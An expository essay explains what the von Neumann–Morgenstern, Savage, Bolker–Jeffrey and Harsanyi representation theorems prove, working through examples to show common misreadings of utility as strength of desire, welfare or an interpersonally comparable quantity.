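# Common misinterpretations of expected-utility representation theorems

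## What the theorems say, and what their functions are defined on

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome and ranks options by their expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A representation theorem connects these numbers to a person's preferences, which are not themselves numerical. It is a proof that if the preferences satisfy certain conditions (the axioms), there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the options in the person's order of preference.

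Economists and philosophers have relied on these theorems for several claims that are not part of any theorem, though some of the claims may be true. Some read the utilities as strengths of desire or amounts of welfare. Others treat a person's betting odds as her beliefs, or her choices as her preferences. Many hold that being rational simply means obeying the axioms.

This example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows the difficulty that the theorems answer. A walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If getting wet has a utility of 0, staying dry with an umbrella to carry has 5, and staying dry with free hands has 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order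 of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. For the theory to give definite advice, some fact about the walker must make one set of numbers right and the other wrong.

Early in the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" doubted that there was any fact about how much more a person prefers one thing to another. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates their case with drinks. If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, we can assign the drinks 3, 2 and 1, but 100, 0 and −8 fit her choices equally well. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey found a solution, which was to consider how a person ranks gambles as well as drinks. The mathematician John von Neumann found the same solution again in a simpler form, which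 he published with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

### Preferences over lotteries

A preference relation compares options two at a time. A ≿ B means that A is at least as preferred as B. A person strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) if A ≿ B but not B ≿ A, and she is indifferent between them (A ∼ B) if both A ≿ B and B ≿ A.

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the options are lotteries, which assign given probabilities to outcomes. An outcome is whatever the utility function assigns a number to, such as a banana, a million dollars or death. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* defines a lottery as a simple probability measure on the set of outcomes, meaning a finite list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1. A sure outcome is a lottery that gives that outcome probability 1. Lotteries can also have lotteries as prizes. For example, a 40%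 chance of a banana and a 60% chance of a fair coin toss between a million dollars and death reduces to a 40% chance of the banana and a 30% chance of each of the other two. In general, for lotteries A and B and a probability p, the mixture pA + (1 − p)B is the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise.

The axioms are conditions on how a person ranks all these lotteries:

- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A (or both).
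- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B and B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C.
- Independence: for any lotteries A, B and C and any probability p above 0, A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C.

Continuity rules out an outcome so good or so bad that no chance of it, however small, could be outweighed. Independence requires that a component shared by two lotteries make no difference to which of them the person prefers. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists a fifth condition, that a person be indifferent between two compound lotteries that lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Here a lottery is just an assignment of probabilities to outcomes, so two such lotteries are the same lottery and the condition holds trivially.

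Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference relation on lotteries satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that, for all lotteries A and B, A ≿ B exactly when the expected value of u is at least as great under A as under B. They also proved that u is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that another function v represents the same preferences in this way if and only if v = au + b for some numbers a and b, with a positive. Economists call such a function a von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility function. Critics dispute completeness, continuity and above all independence, but the proof is valid whether or not they are right.

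Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book does not list independence among its axioms. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, explain why. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used "utility" for a whole class of lotteries among which a person is indifferent, and they assumed that such classes can be mixed just as lotteries can. That makes sense only if replacing a lottery in a mixture with another from its class always leaves the mixture in the same class, which is a form of independence. Their mathematics was correct, but they left the most important axiom implicit, and according to Fishburn and Wakker its absence caused great confusion. In 1948 the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage claimed that a weaker condition was enough, roughly that a mixture of two lotteries never ranks above the better of them or below the worse.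 Paul Samuelson persuaded Savage by letter in 1950 that this was wrong. Norman Dalkey had noticed the hidden assumption in 1949, but his observation received little attention. Edmond Malinvaud was the first to explain it in print, in 1952.

### Building utility from three holidays

The proof is constructive, and a small example shows most of how it works. Suppose that Ana can go sailing in Croatia, go hiking in Wales or spend a week with her cousin in a seaside town, and that she prefers them in that order. We assign 1 to sailing and 0 to the week with her cousin. These numbers are arbitrary. They set the unit and zero of the scale, and any other pair would work as long as sailing gets the higher number.

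We can find a number for hiking by offering Ana a choice between hiking for certain and a lottery in which she goes sailing with probability p and visits her cousin otherwise. At p = 0.9 she takes the lottery, and at p = 0.5 she goes hiking. Continuity guarantees that at some p in between, she is indifferent between hiking and the lottery. If that p is 0.7, hiking gets a utility of 0.7. Independence guarantees that there is only one such p, because it makes a higher chance of sailing always better than a lower one.

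Independence also explains why the expectations of the numbers Ana has supplied match her ranking of lotteries. Let L be a lottery with an even chance of hiking and of the week at her cousin's. Ana is indifferent between hiking and a 0.7 chance of sailing with the cousin otherwise, so independence lets us substitute one for the other. L is therefore as good as a lottery with a 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 chance of sailing and the cousin otherwise. Let M be a lottery with a 0.2 chance of sailing, a 0.2 chance of hiking and a 0.6 chance of the cousin. The same substitution gives M a 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.34 chance of sailing, so Ana must prefer L to M. These chances are also the expected utilities of L and M, because the utility of anything on this scale is the chance of sailing that Ana would accept in its place.

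Ana's preferences between lotteries also determine the utilities of outcomes outside the original range. If she is indifferent between sailing for certain and an even chance of a voyage to Antarctica or the week at her cousin's, the voyage has utility 2, because 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. If she is indifferent between the week at her cousin's and a lottery with a 0.8 chance of sailing and a 0.2 chance of a week in hospital, the week in hospital has utility −4, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0.

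The construction works backwards from Ana's preferences to her utilities by assuming that she maximizes expected utility, and it doesn't depend on how she feels about Wales. It may look circular, because the assumption is also the conclusion. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* answers that any measurement of something hidden relies on an assumption about how it is connected with something we can observe. The method can also fail. If Ana had preferred hiking to every lottery between sailing and her cousin's, even one with a 0.999999 chance of sailing, the method would have given no number for hiking. The theorem shows that for anyone who obeys the axioms, the method always gives each outcome a number, and the expected values of these numbers match the person's preferences across every lottery. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves remarked that they had practically defined utility as the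 thing whose expectation one may calculate.

If we multiply Ana's utilities by 100 and add 50, sailing has 150, hiking 120 and the week at her cousin's 50. These numbers represent her preferences exactly as well as 1, 0.7 and 0 did. Hiking had 70% of the utility of sailing on the old scale and has 80% on the new one, so neither percentage is a fact about Ana. The differences change too, from 0.3 to 30 between sailing and hiking, and from 0.7 to 70 between hiking and the week at her cousin's. But the ratio of one difference to another stays the same, in this case 3 to 7. That ratio restates a preference, since Ana is indifferent between hiking and a lottery that gives her sailing or the week at her cousin's at odds of 7 to 3.

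Temperature scales behave in the same way. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit, and 20 degrees Celsius is 68, so the second temperature is twice the first in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit. But the steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are equal, and they are also equal in Fahrenheit (50 to 68 and 68 to 86). Measurement theorists call a scale whose zero and unit are both conventional an interval scale. For length, only the unit is conventional, so an arm that is four times as long as a pencil in centimeters is also four times as long in inches. Mohs's scale of mineral hardness gives only an order. Topaz has 8 and talc 1, which means only that topaz scratches talc, and any numbers in the same order would do.

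This resolves the umbrella problem, because the two sets of utilities describe people with different preferences over lotteries, who can be expected to get different advice. A walker with utilities 0, 5 and 10 is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and an even chance of the best and worst outcomes. A walker with utilities 2, 4 and 8 is indifferent when the chance of the best outcome is one in three and the worst outcome otherwise occurs, since 1/3 × 8 + 2/3 × 2 = 4.

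The theorem singles out one family of functions only from among those that represent a person's preferences by an expectation. If we square Ana's utilities, hiking drops to 0.49 while sailing and the cousin stay at 1 and 0. The squared numbers are not a vNM utility function for her, because the lottery she finds exactly as good as hiking still has an expectation of 0.7. But if we compute each lottery's expected utility first and then square it (shifting the scale beforehand if any value is negative), the result still ranks every lottery as Ana does, although it is not an expectation. The theorem doesn't explain why we should represent people by an expectation.

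### Savage's theorem: acts, states and outcomes

A lottery's probabilities are given, but those of most choices are not, so Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) starts without them. His example is an omelet. Someone has already broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside it. You can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The egg is either good or rotten, and these are the two states of the world. Breaking it into the bowl yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and no omelet and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. Breaking it into the saucer yields a six-egg omelet if it is good and a five-egg omelet if it is rotten, with a saucer to wash in either case. Throwing it away yields a five-egg omelet either way, and wastes a good egg if it was good.

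For Savage, a state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and an event is a set of states. An outcome, which he calls a consequence, is "anything that may happen to the person". An act is a function from states to outcomes. In his omelet example, each act, such as breaking the egg into the bowl, is therefore a pair of outcomes, one if the egg is good and one if it is rotten. Preferences are a ranking of acts, and none of these definitions uses probability.

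Savage derived probabilities from preferences between bets. Suppose you can bet either that an egg is good or that a coin will land heads, and either bet gives you the better of two prizes if you win and the worse one if you lose. If you prefer the bet on the egg, then by Savage's definition you regard the egg's being good as more likely than heads. One of his axioms requires your preference between the bets to stay the same whatever the two prizes are, as long as one is better than the other. Otherwise, which event counted as more likely could depend on the prizes. This ranks events by likelihood but doesn't give them numbers. The numbers come from dividing the possibilities into small events. Suppose you don't care which of the sixteen possible results of four coin tosses you bet on, so you regard them as equally likely. If you would rather bet on the egg than on any fourteen of these results,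 but would rather bet on any fifteen of them than on the egg, your probability that the egg is good is between 14/16 and 15/16. Using more tosses can make this range as narrow as you like.

Independence reappears in this setting as the sure-thing principle, which requires that a preference between two acts not depend on states in which both acts have the same outcome. Fishburn and Wakker illustrate it with bets on a race of three horses. One bet pays $3, $0 or $7 depending on which horse wins, and another pays $3, $1 or $5. If you prefer the first bet, you should still prefer it when both pay $4 instead of $3 on the first horse. As they point out, this principle is not enough for expected utility. Together with ordering and continuity assumptions, it implies only that the value of an act is a sum of contributions from the separate states. The contribution of $7 if the third horse wins need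 not have any fixed relation to its contribution if the second horse wins. Further axioms are needed to split each contribution into a probability of the state and a utility of the outcome.

Savage proved that if a person's preferences over acts satisfy all of those axioms, there is exactly one probability function on events, and a utility function on outcomes, unique up to positive affine transformation, such that the person prefers one act to another if and only if the first has higher expected utility. The probability function is unique only among representations with state-independent utility, meaning that an outcome has the same utility whichever state obtains.

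Savage's theorem requires a very large set of acts. For each outcome there must be a constant act that yields it in every state, and for any two acts and any event there must be another act that agrees with the first if the event occurs and with the second if it does not. R. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes objected to the constant acts in 1965. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with an example. If total bliss for everyone is an outcome, some act must bring it about in every state, including those in which a meteor has wiped out humanity. Outcomes must also be described carefully. Having a bathing suit is worth more at the beach than at the tennis courts, so "I have a bathing suit" cannot be an outcome, though "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" can. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, adds that the states must be causally independent of what the person does,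 and that the desirability of an outcome must not depend on the state in which it occurs or on what the person believes. Savage's preference relation therefore covers many acts that nobody could perform, and the probabilities and utilities derived from it depend partly on how the person ranks those acts.

### The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem: propositions only

In 1966 the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a theorem that does without these imaginary acts, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a decision theory on it. The theory has only one kind of object, the proposition, such as "It will rain today" or "I take my umbrella to work". Each proposition has a probability and a utility. Jeffrey called the utility its desirability and explained it as the proposition's value as news, meaning how glad or sorry the person would be to learn that it is true.

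Most propositions can be true in several ways, and the desirability of a proposition is an average over those ways, weighted by how probable each would be if the proposition were true. For two propositions X and Y that cannot both be true, the formula is

des(X or Y) = [P(X) × des(X) + P(Y) × des(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

Suppose Ana thinks she has a 0.1 chance of going sailing this summer and a 0.3 chance of going to her cousin's, with desirabilities 1 and 0 as before. The news that she will have one of these two seaside holidays then has a desirability of 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. This is closer to 0 than to 1 because she thinks the week at her cousin's is more likely.

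One of Bolker's axioms imposes this pattern on preferences directly: if X and Y are incompatible and the person prefers X to Y, then "X or Y" must rank strictly between them. Another axiom, impartiality, makes some comparisons of probability possible. Suppose that X and Y are equally desirable, and that Z is incompatible with both and differs from them in desirability. If "X or Z" is as desirable as "Y or Z", then X and Y must be equally probable, since adding Z changes the desirability of each by the same amount. But this test applies only to propositions that the person ranks equally. Preferences alone do not in general determine which of two propositions she thinks more probable.

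The theorem's uniqueness result is therefore weaker. Preferences that satisfy Bolker's axioms can be represented by a probability function P and a desirability function des, but many such pairs fit the same preferences. Suppose a proposition that is certain to be true has desirability 0, since it is no news. Then, for any number λ within a certain range, replacing P(X) by P(X) × (1 + λ des(X)) and des(X) by des(X) × (1 + λ) / (1 + λ des(X)) for every proposition X leaves the ranking of propositions unchanged. For example, suppose that a dry day tomorrow has probability 1/2 and desirability 1, and a wet one has probability 1/2 and desirability −1. With λ = 1/2, the dry day has probability 3/4 and desirability 1, and the wet one has probability 1/4 and desirability −3. With λ = −1/2, the probabilities become 1/4 and 3/4, the dry day's desirability is still 1, and the wet day's is −1/3. The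 same preferences can therefore describe someone who expects good weather and dreads rain or someone who expects rain and barely minds it.

The range of λ shrinks to zero, making P unique, only if desirability is unbounded above and below. James Joyce showed in 1999 that adding a second relation, "more likely than", with its own axioms can also make P unique, but then not everything is derived from preference.

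The three theorems thus differ both in what they start from and in what they deliver.

| Theorem | Preference ranks | Utility belongs to | Probability belongs to | Probability is | Unique up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | lotteries | outcomes | the outcomes in each lottery | given | positive affine transformation of utility |
| Savage | acts (functions from states to outcomes) | outcomes | events (sets of states) | derived | one probability function; positive affine transformation of utility |
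| Bolker–Jeffrey | propositions | propositions | propositions | derived | a joint change of probability and desirability |

In the first two rows one can extend utility to lotteries or acts by taking expectations, but it starts with the outcomes.

### The theorems as conditionals

All three results have the form "if someone's preferences satisfy these axioms, then there are functions that represent them". Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates the axioms, so they are not a counterexample, just as a triangle without a right angle is not a counterexample to Pythagoras's theorem. The theorems do not imply that anyone does or should obey the axioms.

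The theorems yield predictions about behavior only if we add the empirical assumption that people have preferences of the required kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, says that expected utility theory makes faulty predictions in many real-life situations. If so, the people in those situations violate at least one axiom, or their outcomes need a different description, but they have not necessarily made a mistake.

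The theorems yield a norm only with the added premise that a rational person's preferences satisfy the axioms. Savage acknowledged that he needed this premise. He offered his postulates as maxims for a highly idealized person and appealed to his readers' judgment, asking them to consider "how you would react if you noticed yourself violating them", and readers have disagreed. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the argument, it also needs the premise that the function representing the person's preferences is her true utility function. Without that premise, one may conclude that a rational person ranks lotteries as if by the expected value of some function, but not that she ranks them by the expected value of anything she has in mind or cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Lyle Zynda, calls the premise about rational preference the Rationality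 Condition and the step from being representable in a certain way to really being that way the Reality Condition. It regards both as controversial.

Some of the axioms are hard to read as norms of rationality. A commenter on *A Summary of Savage's Foundations for Probability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates rationality axioms, such as transitivity, from structure axioms, such as Savage's P6, which requires that the world can be divided into events as small as one likes. A person who recognizes only two states, a good egg and a rotten one, violates P6 even if she maximizes expected utility perfectly. It would be strange to call her irrational for that, or to say that the world ought to have more states. But Savage's theorem depends on P6, so a reader who finds all the rationality axioms compelling has not yet accepted everything the proof assumes.

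The theorems also don't establish whether utilities explain preferences or preferences explain utilities. One can calculate Ana's preferences over lotteries from her utilities and the probabilities, and her utilities from those preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is compatible with the view that Ana ranks the lotteries as she does because she wants to go sailing a certain amount more than she wants to go hiking. It is also compatible with the view that talk of such amounts is only shorthand for how she ranks the lotteries.

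## $25 or a coin toss for $100: utility as strength of desire or as welfare

Suppose Nora is indifferent between $25 for certain and a coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. Her preferences over lotteries with prizes between $0 and $100 satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the square root of the prize is a vNM utility function for her. This function assigns 0 to $0, 5 to $25 and 10 to $100, so the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.

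The step from $0 to $25 adds 5 units of utility, and so does the step from $25 to $100. This means only that if Nora already had $25, she would be willing, but not eager, to risk it on a coin toss for $75 more. It doesn't follow that she wants the first $25 exactly as much as the next $75, or that the two gains would do her equal good. Any conclusion about how much she wants the money, or how much good it does her, requires a further premise about why she would accept those odds.

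The mathematician Gabriel Cramer supplied such a premise in 1728, when he used the square root to explain a puzzle about a game. Fishburn describes the puzzle in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (1988). Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the game pays 2ⁿ dollars if the first heads comes on the nth toss. Each possible n adds a dollar to the expected payoff, which is therefore infinite, but most people who owned a ticket to play would sell it for a small sum. If the utility of money is its square root, the ticket is worth a little under $6. Cramer used "utility" to mean the use that sensible people can get out of money, which does not depend on their attitude to gambles, whereas Nora's utilities come only from her attitude to gambles.

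### Two explanations of the same choices

Nora may get half as much satisfaction from $25 as from $100 and rank lotteries by the average satisfaction they offer. Or every dollar may matter equally to her, so that $100 is worth four times as much to her as $25, and she may be cautious about risk.

The second explanation can predict exactly the same choices as the first. Let the value of a prize be the number of dollars, and suppose that Nora evaluates a lottery by averaging the square roots of the values and squaring the result. For the coin toss, the average of 0 and 10 is 5, and 5 squared is 25, so the toss is worth $25 to her. For an even chance of $4 or $64, the average of 2 and 8 is also 5, so this lottery is worth $25 too, although its average payoff is $34. A one-in-four chance of $100, with $4 otherwise, gives 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 and is worth $16. On the first explanation, these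 lotteries have expected utilities of 5, 5 and 4, so the ranking is the same. The two explanations rank all other lotteries the same way too, because squaring never changes the order of non-negative numbers. We therefore cannot tell from Nora's choices between lotteries which explanation is correct.

Squaring is only one example. If a person ranks lotteries by expected utility, any strictly increasing function of expected utility ranks them in the same way. Applied to sure prizes, such a function can make the step from $25 to $100 three times as large as the step from $0 to $25, as squaring does, or a hundred times as large. The theorem sets these alternatives aside only because they are not expectations. That is a good reason to use the square root when calculating what Nora will choose. It is no evidence that the square root measures her desires. (Some theories of rational choice include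 a separate attitude to risk, but the second explanation does not need one of these theories to be true, since Nora satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.)

We could try to settle the matter by asking her. Fishburn describes a method without risk, which finds the amount x such that a person's preference for $100 over x is as strong as her preference for x over $0. In his example, x is $40. He calls the resulting function v and vNM utility u. If Nora also answers $40, then v($40) is halfway between v($0) and v($100). But u($25) is halfway between u($0) and u($100), and u($40) is about 63% of the way up, since the square root of 40 is about 6.3 and the square root of 100 is 10. Both functions rank larger sums above smaller ones, and each is unique once we choose a unit and a zero, but neither is a positive affine transformation of the other.

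If Nora ranked lotteries by the expected value of v, she would find the coin toss as good as $40 and would choose it over $25. The claim that people should rank lotteries this way goes back to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. In 1738 he held that each extra unit of wealth has less subjective value than the last, and that a risky prospect is worth its expected subjective value. Nora violates this substantive theory, but she still maximizes expected utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

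R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned against this kind of inference in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), which lists four fallacies about vNM utility. One is inferring equal or unequal strengths of preference from equal or unequal steps in utility. Another is thinking that a person prefers one lottery to another because it has higher utility. We chose the numbers to fit the preference, so they can't explain it unless utility is also a mental state, which the theorem doesn't establish.

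Luce and Raiffa's example of a subtler mistake is to think that, of two lotteries with the same expected utility, a cautious person should prefer the one whose prizes have utilities closer together. Nora's even chance of $4 or $64 has utilities of 2 and 8, while her coin toss has utilities of 0 and 10. Both have an expected utility of 5, so she is indifferent between them. Any caution she has is already reflected in her utilities, and a further deduction for their spread would count it twice. The remaining fallacy is to compare one person's utilities with another's.

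Reading utility as welfare raises a separate problem, because people often prefer things that are not best for themselves. If a father would rather pay for his daughter's music lessons than go on holiday, the lessons have the higher utility for him, even if the holiday would have been better for him. The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* points out that a person who maximizes expected utility cannot sacrifice her own utility for others, since whatever she prefers has the higher utility by definition. She can still sacrifice her welfare, and the post follows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in using a separate quantity for how well people's lives go. To read welfare off Nora's square roots, we would need to assume both that she prefers whatever is better for her and that her attitude to risk reflects how much better it is.

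### The dispute over "measurable" utility

Late nineteenth-century economists used "utility" to mean satisfaction, a psychological quantity that many hoped to measure. Interest in measuring it waned as ordinalism rose, but Fishburn recounts that during the 1920s and 1930s Ragnar Frisch, Oskar Lange and Franz Alt each proposed axioms for comparisons like the one Nora makes when she names $40. They argued that people judge all the time how much more they prefer one thing to another, and that a theory could make these judgments precise. This was the most recent work on measurable utility when von Neumann and Morgenstern's book came out in 1944, and some readers thought the book used "utility" in the older sense.

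Fishburn estimates that it took about ten years to correct the misunderstanding, with help from expositors including Luce and Raiffa. He blames the word "utility", which had long been associated with satisfaction, and the terse and enigmatic way in which von Neumann and Morgenstern stated their axioms. Their book also contains at least one remark that could encourage the mistake. Suppose a person prefers A to an even chance of B or C, where B is better than A and C is worse. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that this is a plausible basis for estimating that her preference for A over C exceeds her preference for B over A. This is the same inference as the one from Nora's choices to the strength of her desires. But the proof doesn't use the remark, and the axioms are only about which of two lotteries a person prefers.

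Daniel Ellsberg's 1954 article *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* distinguished the two notions. The classic notion concerned satisfaction and the current one concerned choices between gambles, and Ellsberg argued that measuring one need not give the same results as measuring the other. In 1958 William Baumol called the current notion "the cardinal utility which is ordinal". It is cardinal because its numbers are unique up to a choice of unit and zero, and ordinal because they come from comparisons of the form "I prefer this lottery to that one", which an ordinalist can accept.

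Mises Institute's *III. Utility Theory* gives a strict version of the ordinalists' complaint, that psychological magnitudes have no objective unit and that a choice demonstrates only that a person prefers one alternative to another. Both points may be correct, and they are reasons not to infer Nora's satisfaction from her choices. But vNM utility requires only choices that show such preferences, so neither point counts against it.

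The misreading lasted well beyond the 1950s. *Retrospective on the Utility Theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern* (Fishburn 1989) explains the original passages on utility one by one, partly because misleading statements about the theory were still appearing. Some theorists wanted to keep the older notion of utility and connect it to choice. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) attribute such a view to the philosopher Patrick Suppes, for whom utility represented differences in preference but still had to be related empirically to what people choose. They call this view choice-based cardinalism and regard it as a major departure from ordinalism, because most economists since the ordinal revolution have been reluctant to admit cardinal utilities at all.

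### When vNM utility does measure strength of preference

In *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* (1982), Rakesh Sarin stated conditions under which u and v agree. He started with a person who can compare differences between acts as well as differences between outcomes. The key assumption is that the strength of her preference between two acts, given one state of the world, does not depend on what both acts would yield in the other states.

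Suppose a ticket pays nothing on either side of Nora's coin. Raising the heads prize to $100 turns the ticket into the coin toss, and then raising the tails prize to $100 turns it into $100 for certain. By Sarin's assumption, Nora's preference for the second improvement is as strong as it would be if heads still paid nothing. If she doesn't care which side of the coin carries a prize, it is also as strong as her preference for the first improvement. The coin toss then lies halfway between $0 and $100 in strength of preference. Nora finds $25 as good as the coin toss, so $25 lies halfway too, and her utilities do measure strength of preference.

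If Nora values every dollar equally and is cautious, she will reject the assumption. The first improvement raises the ticket's value to her from 0 to 25, and the second raises it from 25 to 100. The second is worth three times as much because it removes all the uncertainty. This is coherent, and her preferences between lotteries still satisfy the independence axiom. Sarin's assumption goes beyond von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem by requiring that a component shared by two options not affect how strongly she prefers one to the other. Independence requires only that it not affect which one she prefers.

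Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Cardinal Utility’ and Risky Choice*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for the two functions to coincide up to a positive affine transformation. Such results turn the old controversy into a question about particular people. If we can find out how Nora compares differences, we can also find out whether she satisfies the conditions. She doesn't satisfy them if she names $40 as her midpoint and accepts $25 for the coin toss. An ordinalist will reply that her answer of $40 is only talk, but then there are no comparisons of differences for the conditions to apply to, and the ordinalist has no reason to call vNM utility a measure of strength of preference either.

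John Broome has argued for a different identification, between vNM utility and how good things are for a person. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2017) quotes a passage in which he doubts that we have a clear intuitive concept of how much better one thing is than another. We know that $100 is better for Nora than $25, but perhaps nothing in our ordinary idea of her good determines whether it is better by one unit or by three. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposes that amounts of good get their meaning from how they weigh against each other. When a prospect offers an even chance of a gain and a loss, we have to weigh one against the other, and if they balance exactly, it is natural to call them equal amounts of good.

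This argument replaces Nora's preferences with facts about which lotteries are better for her, and it assumes that those facts satisfy the axioms. If they do, anyone who holds that the gain of $75 is three times as good for her as the loss of $25 is bad, and also that the two balance at even odds, has to explain what "three times as good" means if not that the gain counts for three times as much when we weigh it. One possible answer is that we also weigh benefits at different times in a life and benefits to different people, and a scale that suits those comparisons need not suit gambles.

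### Ann, Ben and two policies

Suppose a town must choose between two policies that affect Ann and Ben. We set the utility of each person's worst relevant outcome at 0 and of their best at 1. Policy X gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0.4, while policy Y gives Ann 0.5 and Ben 0.8. The totals are 1.4 for X and 1.3 for Y, so it may seem that X does more good overall.

But Ben's preferences don't change if we multiply his utilities by 10. He then gets 4 from X and 8 from Y, and the totals are 5 for X and 8.5 for Y. The theorem gives us no reason to prefer either scale. Each person's utilities represent only how that person ranks lotteries, so we can't use them to compare Ann's best and worst outcomes with Ben's. Suppose Ann's outcomes range from a small park to a slightly larger one, and Ben's from losing his home to keeping it. Treating the two ranges as equal would then be a poor way to compare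 what is at stake for them.

If the town chooses X over Y, Ann gains 0.5 of her range and Ben loses 0.4 of his. X is therefore better if Ben's full range counts for less than 1.25 times as much as Ann's, and Y is better if it counts for more. To decide between them, we need a premise about how much Ben's range counts relative to Ann's.

Some writers fill this gap by convention. *VNM expected utility theory* mentions one option, which is to set the utility of $0 to 0 and the utility of $1 to 1 for everyone. This makes sums well defined, but it treats a dollar as equally important to a millionaire and to someone who cannot afford dinner. The post's preferred convention gives everyone's utilities the same mean and variance over a series of decisions, so that nobody can get their way every time by reporting enormous numbers. A group that maximizes such a total is distributing power over its decisions,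 not welfare, as the post points out. Ann and Ben could use this method to decide which charity the town should support, even if the choice made no difference to either of their lives. The procedure might be fair, but its totals would not show which policy did them more good.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi found a more interesting connection between vNM utilities and the overall good. His aggregation theorem starts with a ranking of lotteries for each person and a ranking of the same lotteries for society as a whole, rather than with a sum of utilities. Harsanyi took these rankings to be preferences, while Greaves takes them to be facts about which lotteries are better for each person and which are better overall. The theorem assumes that each person's ranking and the overall ranking satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. It also assumes a version of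 the Pareto principle, which says that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone.

Harsanyi proved that one can then choose a vNM utility function for each person such that the overall ranking orders options by the expected sum of these utilities. A small case shows the central idea of the proof. Suppose that policy P has a utility of 1 for Ann and 0 for Ben, policy Q has 0 for Ann and 1 for Ben, and policy R has 0.5 for each. An even chance of P or Q has an expected utility of 0.5 for each person, so it is as good as R for both and, by the Pareto principle, as good as R overall. Because the overall ranking satisfies the axioms, it has its own vNM function W, and W(R) must be the average of W(P) and W(Q). Similar reasoning about other mixtures shows that W must be a constant plus a positive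 multiple of Ann's utility plus a positive multiple of Ben's.

Those positive numbers are weights. Harsanyi's result can be written as a plain sum because we can choose units for Ann's and Ben's scales that make the weights equal 1. But the right units depend on the overall ranking, which the theorem takes as given. If X is better overall than Y, Ben's weight on the original scales is less than 1.25 times Ann's, and if Y is better, it is more. The theorem is compatible with both rankings. Greaves accepts this criticism and concludes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, in which one person's welfare might count for more than another's.

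Readers who value equality may also object to one of the theorem's premises, the Pareto principle for lotteries. R gives Ann and Ben the same outcome, while the lottery between P and Q is certain to give one of them the best outcome and the other the worst. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself can say that R is better overall, even though neither Ann nor Ben has any reason to prefer it. Greaves notes that people who hold this view have a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle. The theorem still holds, since the objection is to one of its premises.

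### Whether the sums are sums of welfare

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, raised a different problem in the 1970s. If we accept all of Harsanyi's assumptions, and even know how to compare Ann with Ben, the theorem shows that the overall good is a sum of vNM utilities. Utilitarianism is the view that the overall good is a sum of welfare, so Harsanyi still had to show that vNM utility and welfare are the same quantity.

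Suppose that Ann and Ben both have Nora's attitude to lotteries over money for themselves, so that each person's vNM utility is the square root of the dollars they receive, and that the overall ranking gives them equal weight. The town can give $100 to Ann and nothing to Ben, or $36 to each. Total vNM utility is 10 + 0 = 10 under the first plan and 6 + 6 = 12 under the second, so the second ranks higher under Harsanyi's formula. If welfare is also the square root of money, a utilitarian will agree. But suppose instead that each dollar adds one unit of welfare, and that the square root reflects only Ann and Ben's caution about risk. Total welfare is then 100 under the first plan and 72 under the second, so a utilitarian must favor giving the $100 to Ann. Harsanyi's formula in this case adds the square roots of people's welfare, so a gain counts for more if it goes to someone who is badly off.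 Philosophers call such a view prioritarian, and they usually present it as a rival to utilitarianism.

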